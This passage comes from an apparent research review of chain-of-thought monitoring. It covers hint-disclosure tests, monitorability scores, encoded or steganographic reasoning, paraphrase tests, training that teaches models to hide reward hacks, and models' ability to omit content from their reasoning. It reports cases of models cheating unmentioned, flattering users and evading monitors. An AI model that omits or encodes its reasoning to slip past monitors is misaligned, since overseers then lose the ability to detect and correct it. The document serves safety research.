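The model may have needed its reasoning for other parts of the diagnosis and added the effect of the patient's sex at the end, in a single forward pass. To test this, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the item and added the item only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come earlier, while the model was reasoning. The item may have slightly shifted many steps that were about something else.

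This is a problem for the simple division between rationalising and computing. Bürger and colleagues propose considering how much of the necessary reasoning has to be about what the monitor is meant to detect. They expect monitoring to work when the model has to use many consecutive forward passes mainly for that reasoning. A plan to sabotage a project might require this, but a bias does not. They haven't tested this prediction, their tasks were harmless, and their largest model had only 31 billion parameters.

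### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention evaluations work like hint tests. The researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
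- Process evaluations use problems with only a few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts listed three ways to calculate it. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should be able to find one of these methods in the text.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that the researchers can verify independently. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

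The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves honestly in 900, and the monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and 90 of the honest ones. The true positive rate is 0.8, the true negative rate is 0.9, and the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

This score doesn't depend on how often the model cheats. If the model cheated in only 10 of 1,000 runs, the same monitor would still score 0.72, although about nine in ten of its alarms would be false. Researchers can therefore use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates, but a developer would also need to know the number of false alarms.

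Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because a model may choose the hinted answer by chance. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. Then at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%, must be due to the hint. Guan and colleagues give the monitor a perfect true positive score if it flags at least that share. This is lenient, since the hint may have influenced more answers than the minimum. They also combine the true negative rates from runs with and without the hint.

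Small samples caused another problem. An intervention that does nothing will seem to have an effect in some cases by chance, and the monitor then loses points for not finding an influence that wasn't there. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), the same researchers address this by using one part of the samples to decide whether a case qualifies and the rest to calculate its score. An apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to come from this noise.

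A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only the model's actions and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor. These comparisons used OpenAI models as monitors, which may have made OpenAI's models look better than others.

Most of the monitor's misses were on tasks where the model had little need to reason. In one set of tasks, the models lacked tools or information they needed, and some claimed to have finished anyway. Such a lie takes no planning, and the monitor missed a number of them. In the other outcome-property tasks, the few misses the researchers found seemed to come from wrong labels. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the work, also reports very low scores on a test of flattery, in which the model judged who was at fault in a personal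 conflict and could side with the user.

Guan and colleagues also followed two large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose early in both and then mostly held steady, though it fell noticeably in the middle of one. They were cautiously optimistic about monitoring. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought was later found to be less monitorable than those of earlier models on OpenAI's standard evaluations. This fits with Astra's much greater no-CoT ability, although other changes to the model may have contributed.

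### Using a smaller model that reasons longer

Longer reasoning helps the monitor, so a developer might choose a smaller model and have it reason for longer. To test this, Guan and colleagues trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. They gave all of them the same reinforcement learning tasks and then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

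Having a smaller model reason for longer takes extra computation when it runs. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for this extra computation and for a small loss of ability. A developer who already plans to use more computation could get slightly better results by letting the large model reason for longer. Choosing the smaller model gives up that gain for more informative written reasoning. Users may also have to wait longer for an answer.

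The size of the tax in practice is uncertain. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. They also measured ability on mathematics, science and coding, the subjects the models were trained on, so a small model might lose more on unfamiliar work. The trade is possible only if a small enough model can do the job.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it used the hint in a meaningful way. The model can still see its earlier reasoning when it answers, and the monitor also reads the new reasoning. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, so the models' reasoning seems to reveal more than their replies to the user. A developer can ask these questions only in cases that already look suspicious.

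### Informative text or a full account

Some researchers take low disclosure rates as a sign that developers can't rely on the chain of thought. Young argues that monitoring gives a false sense of security if models don't acknowledge what influenced them. At a rate of 25% or 39%, models left most influences unmentioned, and these were hints that the researchers had planted and knew to look for.

Guan and colleagues reply that a monitor needs informative text but doesn't need a complete account. For example, if a model skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, its text is not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow the calculation. They add that complete faithfulness is hard or even impossible to measure.

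The multiplication is an easy case because the monitor can work out what is missing. It usually can't when the missing part is the reason for a decision. For example, a monitor that sees a patient's sex in the record can't tell from this whether it affected the diagnosis. When the question is whether something influenced an answer, disclosure and monitorability are nearly the same thing, and OpenAI's intervention evaluations are a more careful form of hint test. Their reply is therefore convincing for cheating or sabotage that takes several steps, but much less so for bias and flattery.

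Both sides rely mainly on tests in which nobody told the model to hide anything. Researchers also run stress tests, in which they instruct or train a model to get past a monitor. Emmons and colleagues say their legibility and coverage scores complement stress tests but do not replace them, and the same is true of disclosure rates.

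## Reasoning encoded in text that readers cannot decode

Anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought assumes that the model uses the words roughly as a reader would understand them. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. How a written token affects later computation depends on what the network has learned to do with it, and a network could learn uses that no reader would guess.

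Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call reasoning encoded when a model's progress towards an answer depends on conventions in the text beyond its normal meaning. Unlike filler tokens, encoded text stops working if someone changes the relevant words.

Readers can also lose track of a model's reasoning when the model abbreviates heavily or drifts into garbled phrases and mixed languages. Even in plain English, the model may write down a result for later use without explaining where it came from. A code hidden in ordinary-looking prose is the most dangerous possibility, because readers would think they had understood the text.

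### Words as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person loses all memory of what has happened since they came in. In each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, do several calculations in their head before recording one of them, and use abbreviations that only they understand. An outside observer could easily misread the board.

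The key-value cache doesn't spoil the comparison, because the network could rebuild the whole cache from the tokens. A human reader can't, of course.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between state and explanation with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes down each number and reads the list back needs the first five to compute the sixth. But the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 doesn't explain how the program got 42, since it contains none of the multiplications, and a different method could have produced the same list. If the program added ten to every number it wrote and subtracted ten whenever it read one, it would still get the right results, but the list would look wrong to an outsider.

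Levy and colleagues conclude from this example that researchers should decode reasoning tokens as state and stop reading them as text. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the example shows only that private meanings are possible, not that models have them. A token can also store state while keeping its ordinary meaning. For instance, in the television example from Lanham and colleagues, the model calculated with the altered percentage just as a person would.

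Still, it is hard to tell from the text which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step contributes to the outcome and compares this with how important the step looks to a reader. The text indicated reasonably well which steps were consequential in responses that ended in a wrong answer, but hardly at all in correct ones. This is a problem for monitoring because a harmful plan that succeeds probably resembles a correct answer more than a mistake.

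### Why tokens mostly keep their human meanings

Korbak and colleagues attribute the readability of current models' reasoning to a "natural language prior". To predict human text during pretraining, a network has to process "340" as a quantity and "therefore" as a sign that a conclusion is coming. When the model later writes out its reasoning, the same weights process that text. To reason in a private code, the model would need either different weights or extra computation to translate the code into something its existing weights can use.

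Despite their doubts about reading the text, Levy and colleagues consider a similar hypothesis, that pretraining may favour reasoning that follows the text's ordinary meaning, because an elaborate code would depart from patterns in the training text or require more computation. They leave open whether this is true.

The prior weakens if later training stops depending on human language. Before reasoning models, language models were trained almost entirely on text that people had written or judged. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer doesn't depend on such text, and Korbak and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English. Tokens invented for a model's own use would have no human meaning from the start.

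The way the prior weakens also matters. If the exact wording makes no difference to the answer, an outcome reward doesn't constrain it, so the wording can drift at random. This drift makes the text harder to read but doesn't give the model a second language to reason in. If an unusual wording helps the model compute, the reward will reinforce it. Sheffield and colleagues note that a little direct training towards English might keep the text legible without destroying its faithfulness, if the shift comes from random drift or mild pressure. The same training could also make a loss of faithfulness harder to notice.

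Levy and colleagues suggest that the most useful text for a model's next computation may be redundant, out of order or opaque to people, while a neat English narrative may leave out something the model needs. Nobody has shown how large this conflict between usefulness and readability is in practice. If it is small, the model's prior toward readable text may survive a lot of reinforcement learning.

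### Shorthand and compression

Strong models can leave out steps that they no longer need to write. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) studied this in GPT-6 Astra, among other models. OpenAI hides Astra's own reasoning, so the researchers used a custom tool to get the model to write intermediate reasoning. Compared with other models, Astra settled on a correct approach earlier, did elementary steps internally and wrote out only the crucial ones.

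Text obtained in this way might be a justification the model composed afterwards. To check, the researchers used the same method on open models, where they could compare the extracted reasoning with the real chain of thought. The extracted reasoning gave about the same accuracy as the real chain of thought and much higher accuracy than answering directly. The extracted reasoning is therefore useful evidence about style, but similar accuracy doesn't prove that Astra's hidden reasoning looks the same.

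A reader needs enough knowledge to fill in the steps that a reasoning text leaves out. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this by giving weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measuring how well they could finish the task. Across 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 models, the best-performing models and the most efficient models produced the texts that were least useful to weaker models.

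This matters for developers who want to save money by using a small model as the monitor. On mathematical and logical reasoning, the texts that helped weak models finish a task were also those that weak monitors could verify. The link was weaker when the reasoning consisted mostly of facts.

A stronger monitor could fill in more of the skipped steps, though not a skipped motive.

### Garbled text

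OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on the post *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that this can't be an efficient shorthand, since an efficient writer wouldn't repeat words, and suggests that o3's language drifted because nothing in its training rewarded a humanlike style. Another remark in the same discussion compares such reasoning to illegible personal notes, which would mean that the words still contribute to the reasoning.

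The repetition is good evidence against efficiency as an explanation, but mainly for the repeated words. The unusual words around them could still be useful to the model.

Measurements of illegibility have also gone wrong for a mundane reason. A 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote text that was very hard to follow. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code, but a different company ran the model. Both runs used 100 graduate-level science questions without answer options and three attempts at each, and GPT-4o gave higher scores to less legible reasoning.

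| | Original provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Reasoning texts with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No text from the second provider scored above 5. On the questions where the original reasoning had been most garbled, 78% of the original answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of the second provider's. This difference suggests that something was wrong with the first provider's setup. The gibberish therefore doesn't look like a superior private language, and the score of 4.31 shouldn't be treated as a property of R1.

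The original paper's author found the re-run convincing and accepted that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims. The author also replied, fairly, that garbled reasoning could help a model more than no reasoning but less than clear reasoning would. If so, a model could still benefit from text that a monitor can't read. In a further test with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, legibility had little overall relation to correctness, although on many individual questions accuracy went up or down with it. That test is hard to interpret if it had the same provider problem.

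OpenAI's own reports also contain strange text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes an account of misaligned agents in which OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" next to excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Outsiders would presumably have struggled to understand the excerpts alone. But OpenAI could translate them, and text that people or other models can learn to translate is a much smaller problem than text that looks innocent.

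### Codes in ordinary-looking prose

A hidden code could exist even if models cannot reason in it, and models that can reason in one might not do so unprompted. Zamir showed in 2024 that undetectable encoding is possible in theory, using a cryptographic method for hiding messages in a language model's output. Reasoning in a code is harder than hiding a finished message, because the model must write intermediate results in the code, read them back and compute with them.

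Liu and colleagues cite Skaf and colleagues (2025), among others, for evidence that models can put hidden information into natural-looking reasoning. They also built test models by training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 5,000 examples per task in which a fixed code replaced numbers and key terms. They supplied the code in training and again in the prompt, so the experiment shows that a small model can follow a given code, not that it would invent one. They also found it hard to train such models without losing accuracy.

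Prompting gives a better idea of what a model can do without special training. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* reports tests in which frontier models had to solve problems under severe restrictions on how they wrote their reasoning. They did better than with no reasoning, which at first seems to suggest that the oddly worded text carried the calculation.

The transcripts make it unlikely that the models were translating useful reasoning into the permitted words. If they were, transcripts with recognisable traces of such reasoning should have led to correct answers more often than seemingly meaningless ones. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* found little evidence of this, apart from a few hand-picked cases. The paper tentatively suggests that translating and solving the problem compete for the same computation, so models do worse under stranger restrictions. This is compatible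 with *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2025), in which models struggled to reason in ciphered language.

The remaining benefit may have come partly from the extra token positions, as it does with filler tokens. If so, the model would be doing parallel computation that the restricted text doesn't show, without encoding a long chain of dependent steps in that text.

### What happens when someone rewords the reasoning

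If a model relies on particular words or formatting in its reasoning, paraphrasing that reasoning should lower the model's accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, the model was probably using the plain meaning.

Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a score. Let p₁ be the probability that the model gives its original answer after its original reasoning, and p₂ the probability of the same answer after a paraphrase:

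paraphrasability = (log p₂ − log p₁) / −(log p₂ + log p₁)

A score near 0 means rewording made almost no difference, and a score near −1 means the original answer became far less likely. The score can exaggerate small changes when a model is very confident. A fall from 99% to 90% gives −0.83, while a fall from 90% to 50% gives only −0.74, although the second drop is much larger. Liu and colleagues sensibly compare each model with its own scores before training instead of applying a fixed threshold.

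They tried it on three kinds of puzzle, including working out dates. A small model could solve 15% to 18% of these without written reasoning and more than 90% with it. The score separated the models trained to use a code from healthy ones, and results were similar with a second paraphrasing model. But the signal was clearest early in training and sometimes faded later, so a developer who tested only the finished model might miss a code that an earlier test would have caught.

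In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for encoded reasoning in an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which nobody had trained to use a code. They collected 10,000 chains of thought that had led to correct answers in mathematics and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Then they trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model to imitate the originals and another to imitate the paraphrases. If the original wording had carried hidden reasoning, the copy trained on paraphrases should have learned less.

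The two copies scored almost the same on 1,500 test attempts. Results were slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the reasoning in separate chunks, which made its style less consistent. For comparison, they trained some models to write nothing before the answer and others to count from 1 to 3,000. Both groups did poorly, so the models needed the content of the reasoning and not only the extra positions.

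To estimate how much encoded reasoning the test could have missed, the researchers assumed that paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any link between the wording and the later reasoning. Encoded reasoning could then account for at most five times the gap in accuracy, or about 7 percentage points. That is reassuring, because written reasoning as a whole improved accuracy by more than 50 points, but the limit is rough. A limit of 7 points implies a measured gap of about 1.4 points, and each score had a standard error of about 1 point. If the true gap were 3 points, the limit would be 15. The assumption of a fifth is also a judgement, and the first few legible steps may provide most of the benefit, which would leave more room for encoded reasoning.

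The result makes it unlikely that this version of the model depended heavily on wording or formatting to solve mathematics problems. It doesn't rule out several other possibilities:

- A code could use the meaning of the text, for instance which example the model chooses to discuss. A good paraphrase would preserve that.
- A paraphraser could change the wording in a consistent way, such as turning every numbered list into a bulleted one. The pattern would survive in a new form, and the second copy could learn it. The researchers tried to prevent this by standardising the format and adding randomness.
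- The model might use a code only in situations where it has something to conceal, which mathematics problems don't test.
- Later models have had different training, so each of them needs its own test.

A fall in accuracy would also be ambiguous, because reading unfamiliar text can apparently distract a model even if it doesn't encode its reasoning. Accuracy fell by 7% when the researchers asked the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without rewording anything. They therefore trained a new copy of the model on the paraphrases instead of rewriting the original's reasoning while it worked.

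Paraphrasing can also serve as a safeguard if a second model rewrites each piece of reasoning before the first model continues. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that a model trained together with a paraphraser might learn a code that survives the rewriting. The paper therefore suggests adding the paraphraser only after training. If the model then performs as well as before, that is some evidence that it doesn't rely on encoded reasoning.

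### Measurements on frontier models

Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", although it finds the model harder to monitor than its predecessors. Davies and Bearman report that Google also publishes a legibility score on a scale from 0 to 4. They want every developer to publish one, using an AI grader checked against human ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic define and measure legibility differently, so outsiders can't tell whose models' reasoning is easiest to read.

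A legibility score wouldn't detect a code hidden in ordinary prose, because the prose could still receive full marks. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend a separate set of tests: paraphrasing the text to detect hidden codes, planting hints to detect reasoning that only justifies an answer, and altering or removing text to detect reasoning that the model doesn't use. No leading developer publishes results for the full set.

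OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. It does report that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when researchers ask it to. The decline in Astra's monitorability therefore seems to come from the model leaving information out of its chain of thought.

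OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That would follow if Astra can't reason in a code, because a long harmful plan would then have to appear in readable text. But failing to find a code is weaker evidence than showing that the model doesn't need one. A paraphrase test on problems that Astra can't solve without writing would check more directly whether it needs a code, especially if Astra had an incentive to hide its reasoning on some of those problems.

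## How training changes what a model writes down

A model can keep something from a monitor without using a code by leaving it out of its chain of thought. Training can teach a model to omit things it used to write, even when its developers want it to keep writing them.

Researchers have studied this mostly through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected results. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls a hack explicit if an observer can see it in the model's output, including its chain of thought, and implicit if the chain of thought masks it with plausible but made-up reasoning. The worry is that training turns explicit hacks into implicit ones.

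### How reward removes a mention

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses to a task, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the network's weights to make the better responses more likely. In a simple version, the adjustment for one response is proportional to

(R − b) · Σ ∇ log p(i), summed over every token i in the response

Here R is the reward for the response, b is the average reward for responses to the same task, and ∇ log p(i) is the direction in which to move the weights to make token i more likely. The sum usually covers both the reasoning and the final answer. The software doesn't identify which sentence earned the reward, so if a response scores above average, the update moves the weights toward making every token in it more likely.

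Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task succeeds 30% of the time, cheating always passes the tests, and passing earns a reward of 1. The developer adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and subtracts 0.8 whenever the text mentions cheating. Openly planned cheating now earns 0.2, less than the 0.3 that honest attempts earn on average, but cheating that the text never mentions still earns 1. If the model produces such a response even occasionally, training will make it more common, and the monitor will report less cheating even though the total amount has increased.

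A model penalized for writing out its plan to cheat will keep cheating without the written plan only if the cheating still earns its reward. A grader that also inspected the program and caught the cheating would discourage the cheating itself. The model must also be able to cheat without writing out its plan. If it needs the written steps, responses that omit them will fail, and the penalty will reduce cheating as the developer hoped. The penalty's effect therefore depends partly on the model's no-CoT ability.

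### Penalties on the reasoning text

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a language model to monitor the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3-mini during coding tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). This caught far more reward hacking than reading only actions and outputs, and it worked even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini. But when the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, penalising stated intentions to cheat, strong enough pressure taught the model to cheat without stating them.

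OpenAI says it is committed to not putting such pressure directly on the reasoning of its frontier models. But it has disclosed that it accidentally graded reasoning text in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case where the text did change. In a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning and was not part of any production model, the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the text rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less common.

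The share of hacks the model mentioned fell from 88.8% at the start of training to 63.6% at the end, a relative fall of 28%. Its use of hacking terms fell much more, so the remaining mentions probably also became shorter or vaguer. If so, the detection rate would fall more for a monitor that searches for particular words than for one that can understand a hint.

In a comparable run without visible thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the text therefore probably caused the change, although this is one comparison between small runs. Also, 11.2% of hacks were already silent at the start, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce, as in the coding example above.

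### Spillover from rewarding only the answer

A developer can hide the reasoning from the grader and score only the final answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that reward then shapes the reasoning only indirectly, so the reasoning may still contain what the model has learned to leave out of its answers. Young's experiment fits this, since the models mentioned the planted hints far more often in their reasoning than in their answers.

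Indirect pressure can still do damage, and Korbak's talk lists it as a separate threat from direct pressure. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 study of output-only supervision by Drori and colleagues as evidence that such supervision can obfuscate a model's reasoning.

A grader can change a model's reasoning without ever reading it. Suppose the grader penalises answers that admit to special-casing the tests. The model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answer, so training that makes the admission less likely in the answer can also make it less likely in the reasoning.

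The model's answer depends on the reasoning before it, so an answer is more likely to contain the admission if the reasoning does. Responses whose reasoning omits the admission therefore score higher on average. Because the training adjustment covers every token, it strengthens the omission in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

If one network wrote the reasoning and another wrote the answer, the change could not spread between them through shared weights. Training would still favor clean reasoning, though, unless it also excluded the penalty from updates on the reasoning tokens.

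### Shortcuts that need no writing

Models leave some reward hacks out of their chain of thought even when no grader has penalised mentioning them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an open 30-billion-parameter model in three settings where it could hack the reward within a single forward pass.

In one setting, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, such as that new streetlights contained cameras to watch them. Summaries of past conversations showed whether the user tended to trust AI or doubt it. Training rewarded the model for agreeing with trusting users and for giving sceptical users a reasonable answer. The trained model's chain of thought rarely included the reason it contradicted some users and not others.

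In another setting, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and list every possible objection to each link. The grader read these objections before it judged the links, so an honest list could lower the model's reward. Biddulph and Carroll expected the model to learn to stop criticising its own work, which they counted as the hack.

Across the three settings, models that frequently hacked mentioned it inconsistently, and generally only in passing. The researchers deliberately chose hacks that need no written reasoning, so whether a model mentions them depends on its propensity to do so. The results provide little evidence about cheating that takes many steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where reinforcement learning made models rely more on hints without making them disclose this proportionally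 more often.

### When training makes reasoning more informative

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI found in 2025 that it did little harm to monitorability at the scale then in use, and Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that it can even help. They trained two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, rewarding them only for correct answers in the right format. They tested mainly whether a monitor could tell when planted hints had influenced the models, and scored monitorability as Guan and colleagues did.

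The table gives the gains in this score, averaged over both models on science, code and general questions:

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

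The early gains are probably too high because they use the best score from the first 300 steps. The best of several noisy scores will usually beat the starting score even if nothing has changed. The differences between rows are more informative, since this bias should affect all rows similarly.

Instruction-following data helped most at first, and a mixture of subjects kept helping the longest. Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. After 600 steps on the other three subjects, another 600 steps on instructions gave the larger model a peak score of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for training on the three subjects alone. For the smaller model, the peaks were 0.57 and 0.42. The models that finished with instructions trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, but the small late gains in the table suggest that extra steps alone wouldn't have raised the scores this much.

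Other training conditions reduced monitorability. After training on science, the larger model was less monitorable on code questions and on tests for deliberate underperformance. The smaller model, trained on mathematics, had an average score of 0.39 after easy problems and 0.21 after hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that it solved too few of the hard problems to get a useful signal from the reward.

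Allowing longer responses during training also lowered the smaller model's score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but they varied how long models reasoned after training, so the two results don't conflict.

It isn't clear that the improved scores mean the models' answers depend more on their written reasoning. As monitorability rose, the models' responses became less varied, and both the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt. The answer also tended to attend less to the reasoning. Since the hints were in the prompt, a model that refers to its prompt more often may mention more of them without relying more on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability.

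They checked by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed too. On most tasks, the larger model's answers followed the reasoning more closely in the versions that were easier to monitor. The link was less consistent in the smaller model.

The models in these experiments lost no reward for mentioning a hint, whereas Google's run applied training pressure to the text itself. That difference could explain why monitorability improved in one case and fell in the other. Developers can also reward informative reasoning directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that doing so substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it.

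### How well models can control their reasoning

Reward can train a model to stop mentioning something even if the model has no general skill at hiding things. Deliberate concealment requires more skill, because the model has to control what it writes while working on the task. CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning text, is a proxy for this skill.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. The test suite contains over 13,000 tasks, each combining a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction such as to write the reasoning only in lowercase or to avoid certain keywords in it. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction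 but kept breaking it, so they had evidently understood it.

Larger models did somewhat better, but compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. This may be partly because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to slip. If a model has a 99% chance of complying in each sentence, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 sentences without a slip and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. The same would apply to a model trying to keep a secret, since one slip might be enough to reveal it.

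More reinforcement learning also seemed to help monitoring by lowering controllability, which fell by more than a factor of ten while an open model with 7 billion parameters trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point, but it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. It therefore decided to publish the scores of future frontier models as an early warning.

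In April, METR (2026) reported that a small amount of fine-tuning raised average controllability across four models from 2.9% to 8.8% on kinds of instructions that were not in the fine-tuning data. Controllability was still low, but the increase suggests that a developer could raise it by accident.

In November, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase controllability. This seems to conflict with the earlier result on reinforcement learning. The results may differ because the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics, where following instructions about style earns no reward, while developers train frontier models on a much wider range of tasks. Model-generated data may increase controllability because a model that learns to reason by imitating another model's text could learn to vary its reasoning much as it varies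 the style of an essay. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet.

The AI Security Institute's December tests are more relevant to monitoring. According to 凤凰网科技, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones. It was still very hard for the recent models to sustain this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

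Controllability hasn't risen steadily with each new model, though. Cheng reported in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before OpenAI's test suite existed, had more control over its reasoning than any current model. So a developer can release a model with a lot of control over its reasoning without knowing it.

### Why ability isn't evidence of omission in use

AISI's tests covered only models that were explicitly told to leave something out. To conceal a plan in ordinary use, a model would have to omit the relevant parts without being told. It would need a reason to do so and would have to recognise what would look suspicious to a monitor. AISI's report gives no figures for how common such omissions are in practice.

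Low controllability doesn't prove that a model is open about its reasoning, either. Nothing in Google's account suggests that anyone told the model to hide its hacks, but the model left more of them unmentioned as training continued. A model could learn not to mention one kind of hack and still be unable to write its reasoning in lowercase when asked.

*astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information. This finding is better evidence about what a model does by default, but it doesn't show whether training taught Astra to leave out such information or whether Astra just has less need to write it.

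*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether higher controllability leads to lower monitorability in practice, but cites a study in which more controllable models were more likely to obfuscate their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. Yong and colleagues have since found a more direct link. They trained an open model to be highly controllable, without any examples of evading a monitor, and gave it hidden side tasks. The monitorability score was 0.94 for the original model, compared with 0.68 for the controllable version when it wasn't asked to hide anything and 0.22 when it was told to.

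The fall from 0.94 to 0.68 matters more for ordinary use, because it suggests that training for control can change a model's habits as well as its abilities. However, researchers built this model to be unusually controllable, so the result doesn't show how often commercial models omit things. The difference between 0.68 and 0.22 shows how much a test with explicit instructions could overestimate spontaneous omission.

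The effect was smaller when the side task required written reasoning. When nobody asked it to hide anything, the controllable version scored 0.07 below the original on hidden physics problems that the model couldn't solve without writing, and 0.16 below on those it could. Yong and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought.

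## Architectures that carry reasoning outside the text

In a standard transformer, a result from a high layer can return to a low layer only as a written token. Developers can build other routes. Some designs run a token's activations through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Others pass activations from one token, one draft or even one conversation to the next. Both let the model reason for longer without producing text that a monitor could check.

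How much longer depends on where and how often the activations re-enter the network. The designs can be compared by their opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that passes through no readable step. The examples below start from the same 60-layer model as before, with a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Each layer has a depth of 86, so a whole forward pass has a depth of 5,160.

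### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times for each token. In Geiping and colleagues' 2025 design, a few opening layers process the input, a middle block runs repeatedly, and a few closing layers predict the next token. Each run of the middle block receives the previous run's result and the opening layers' output, so the original input stays available throughout.

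If a layers run once and b layers run k times, the depth of the example model becomes

depth ≈ 86 · (a + k·b)

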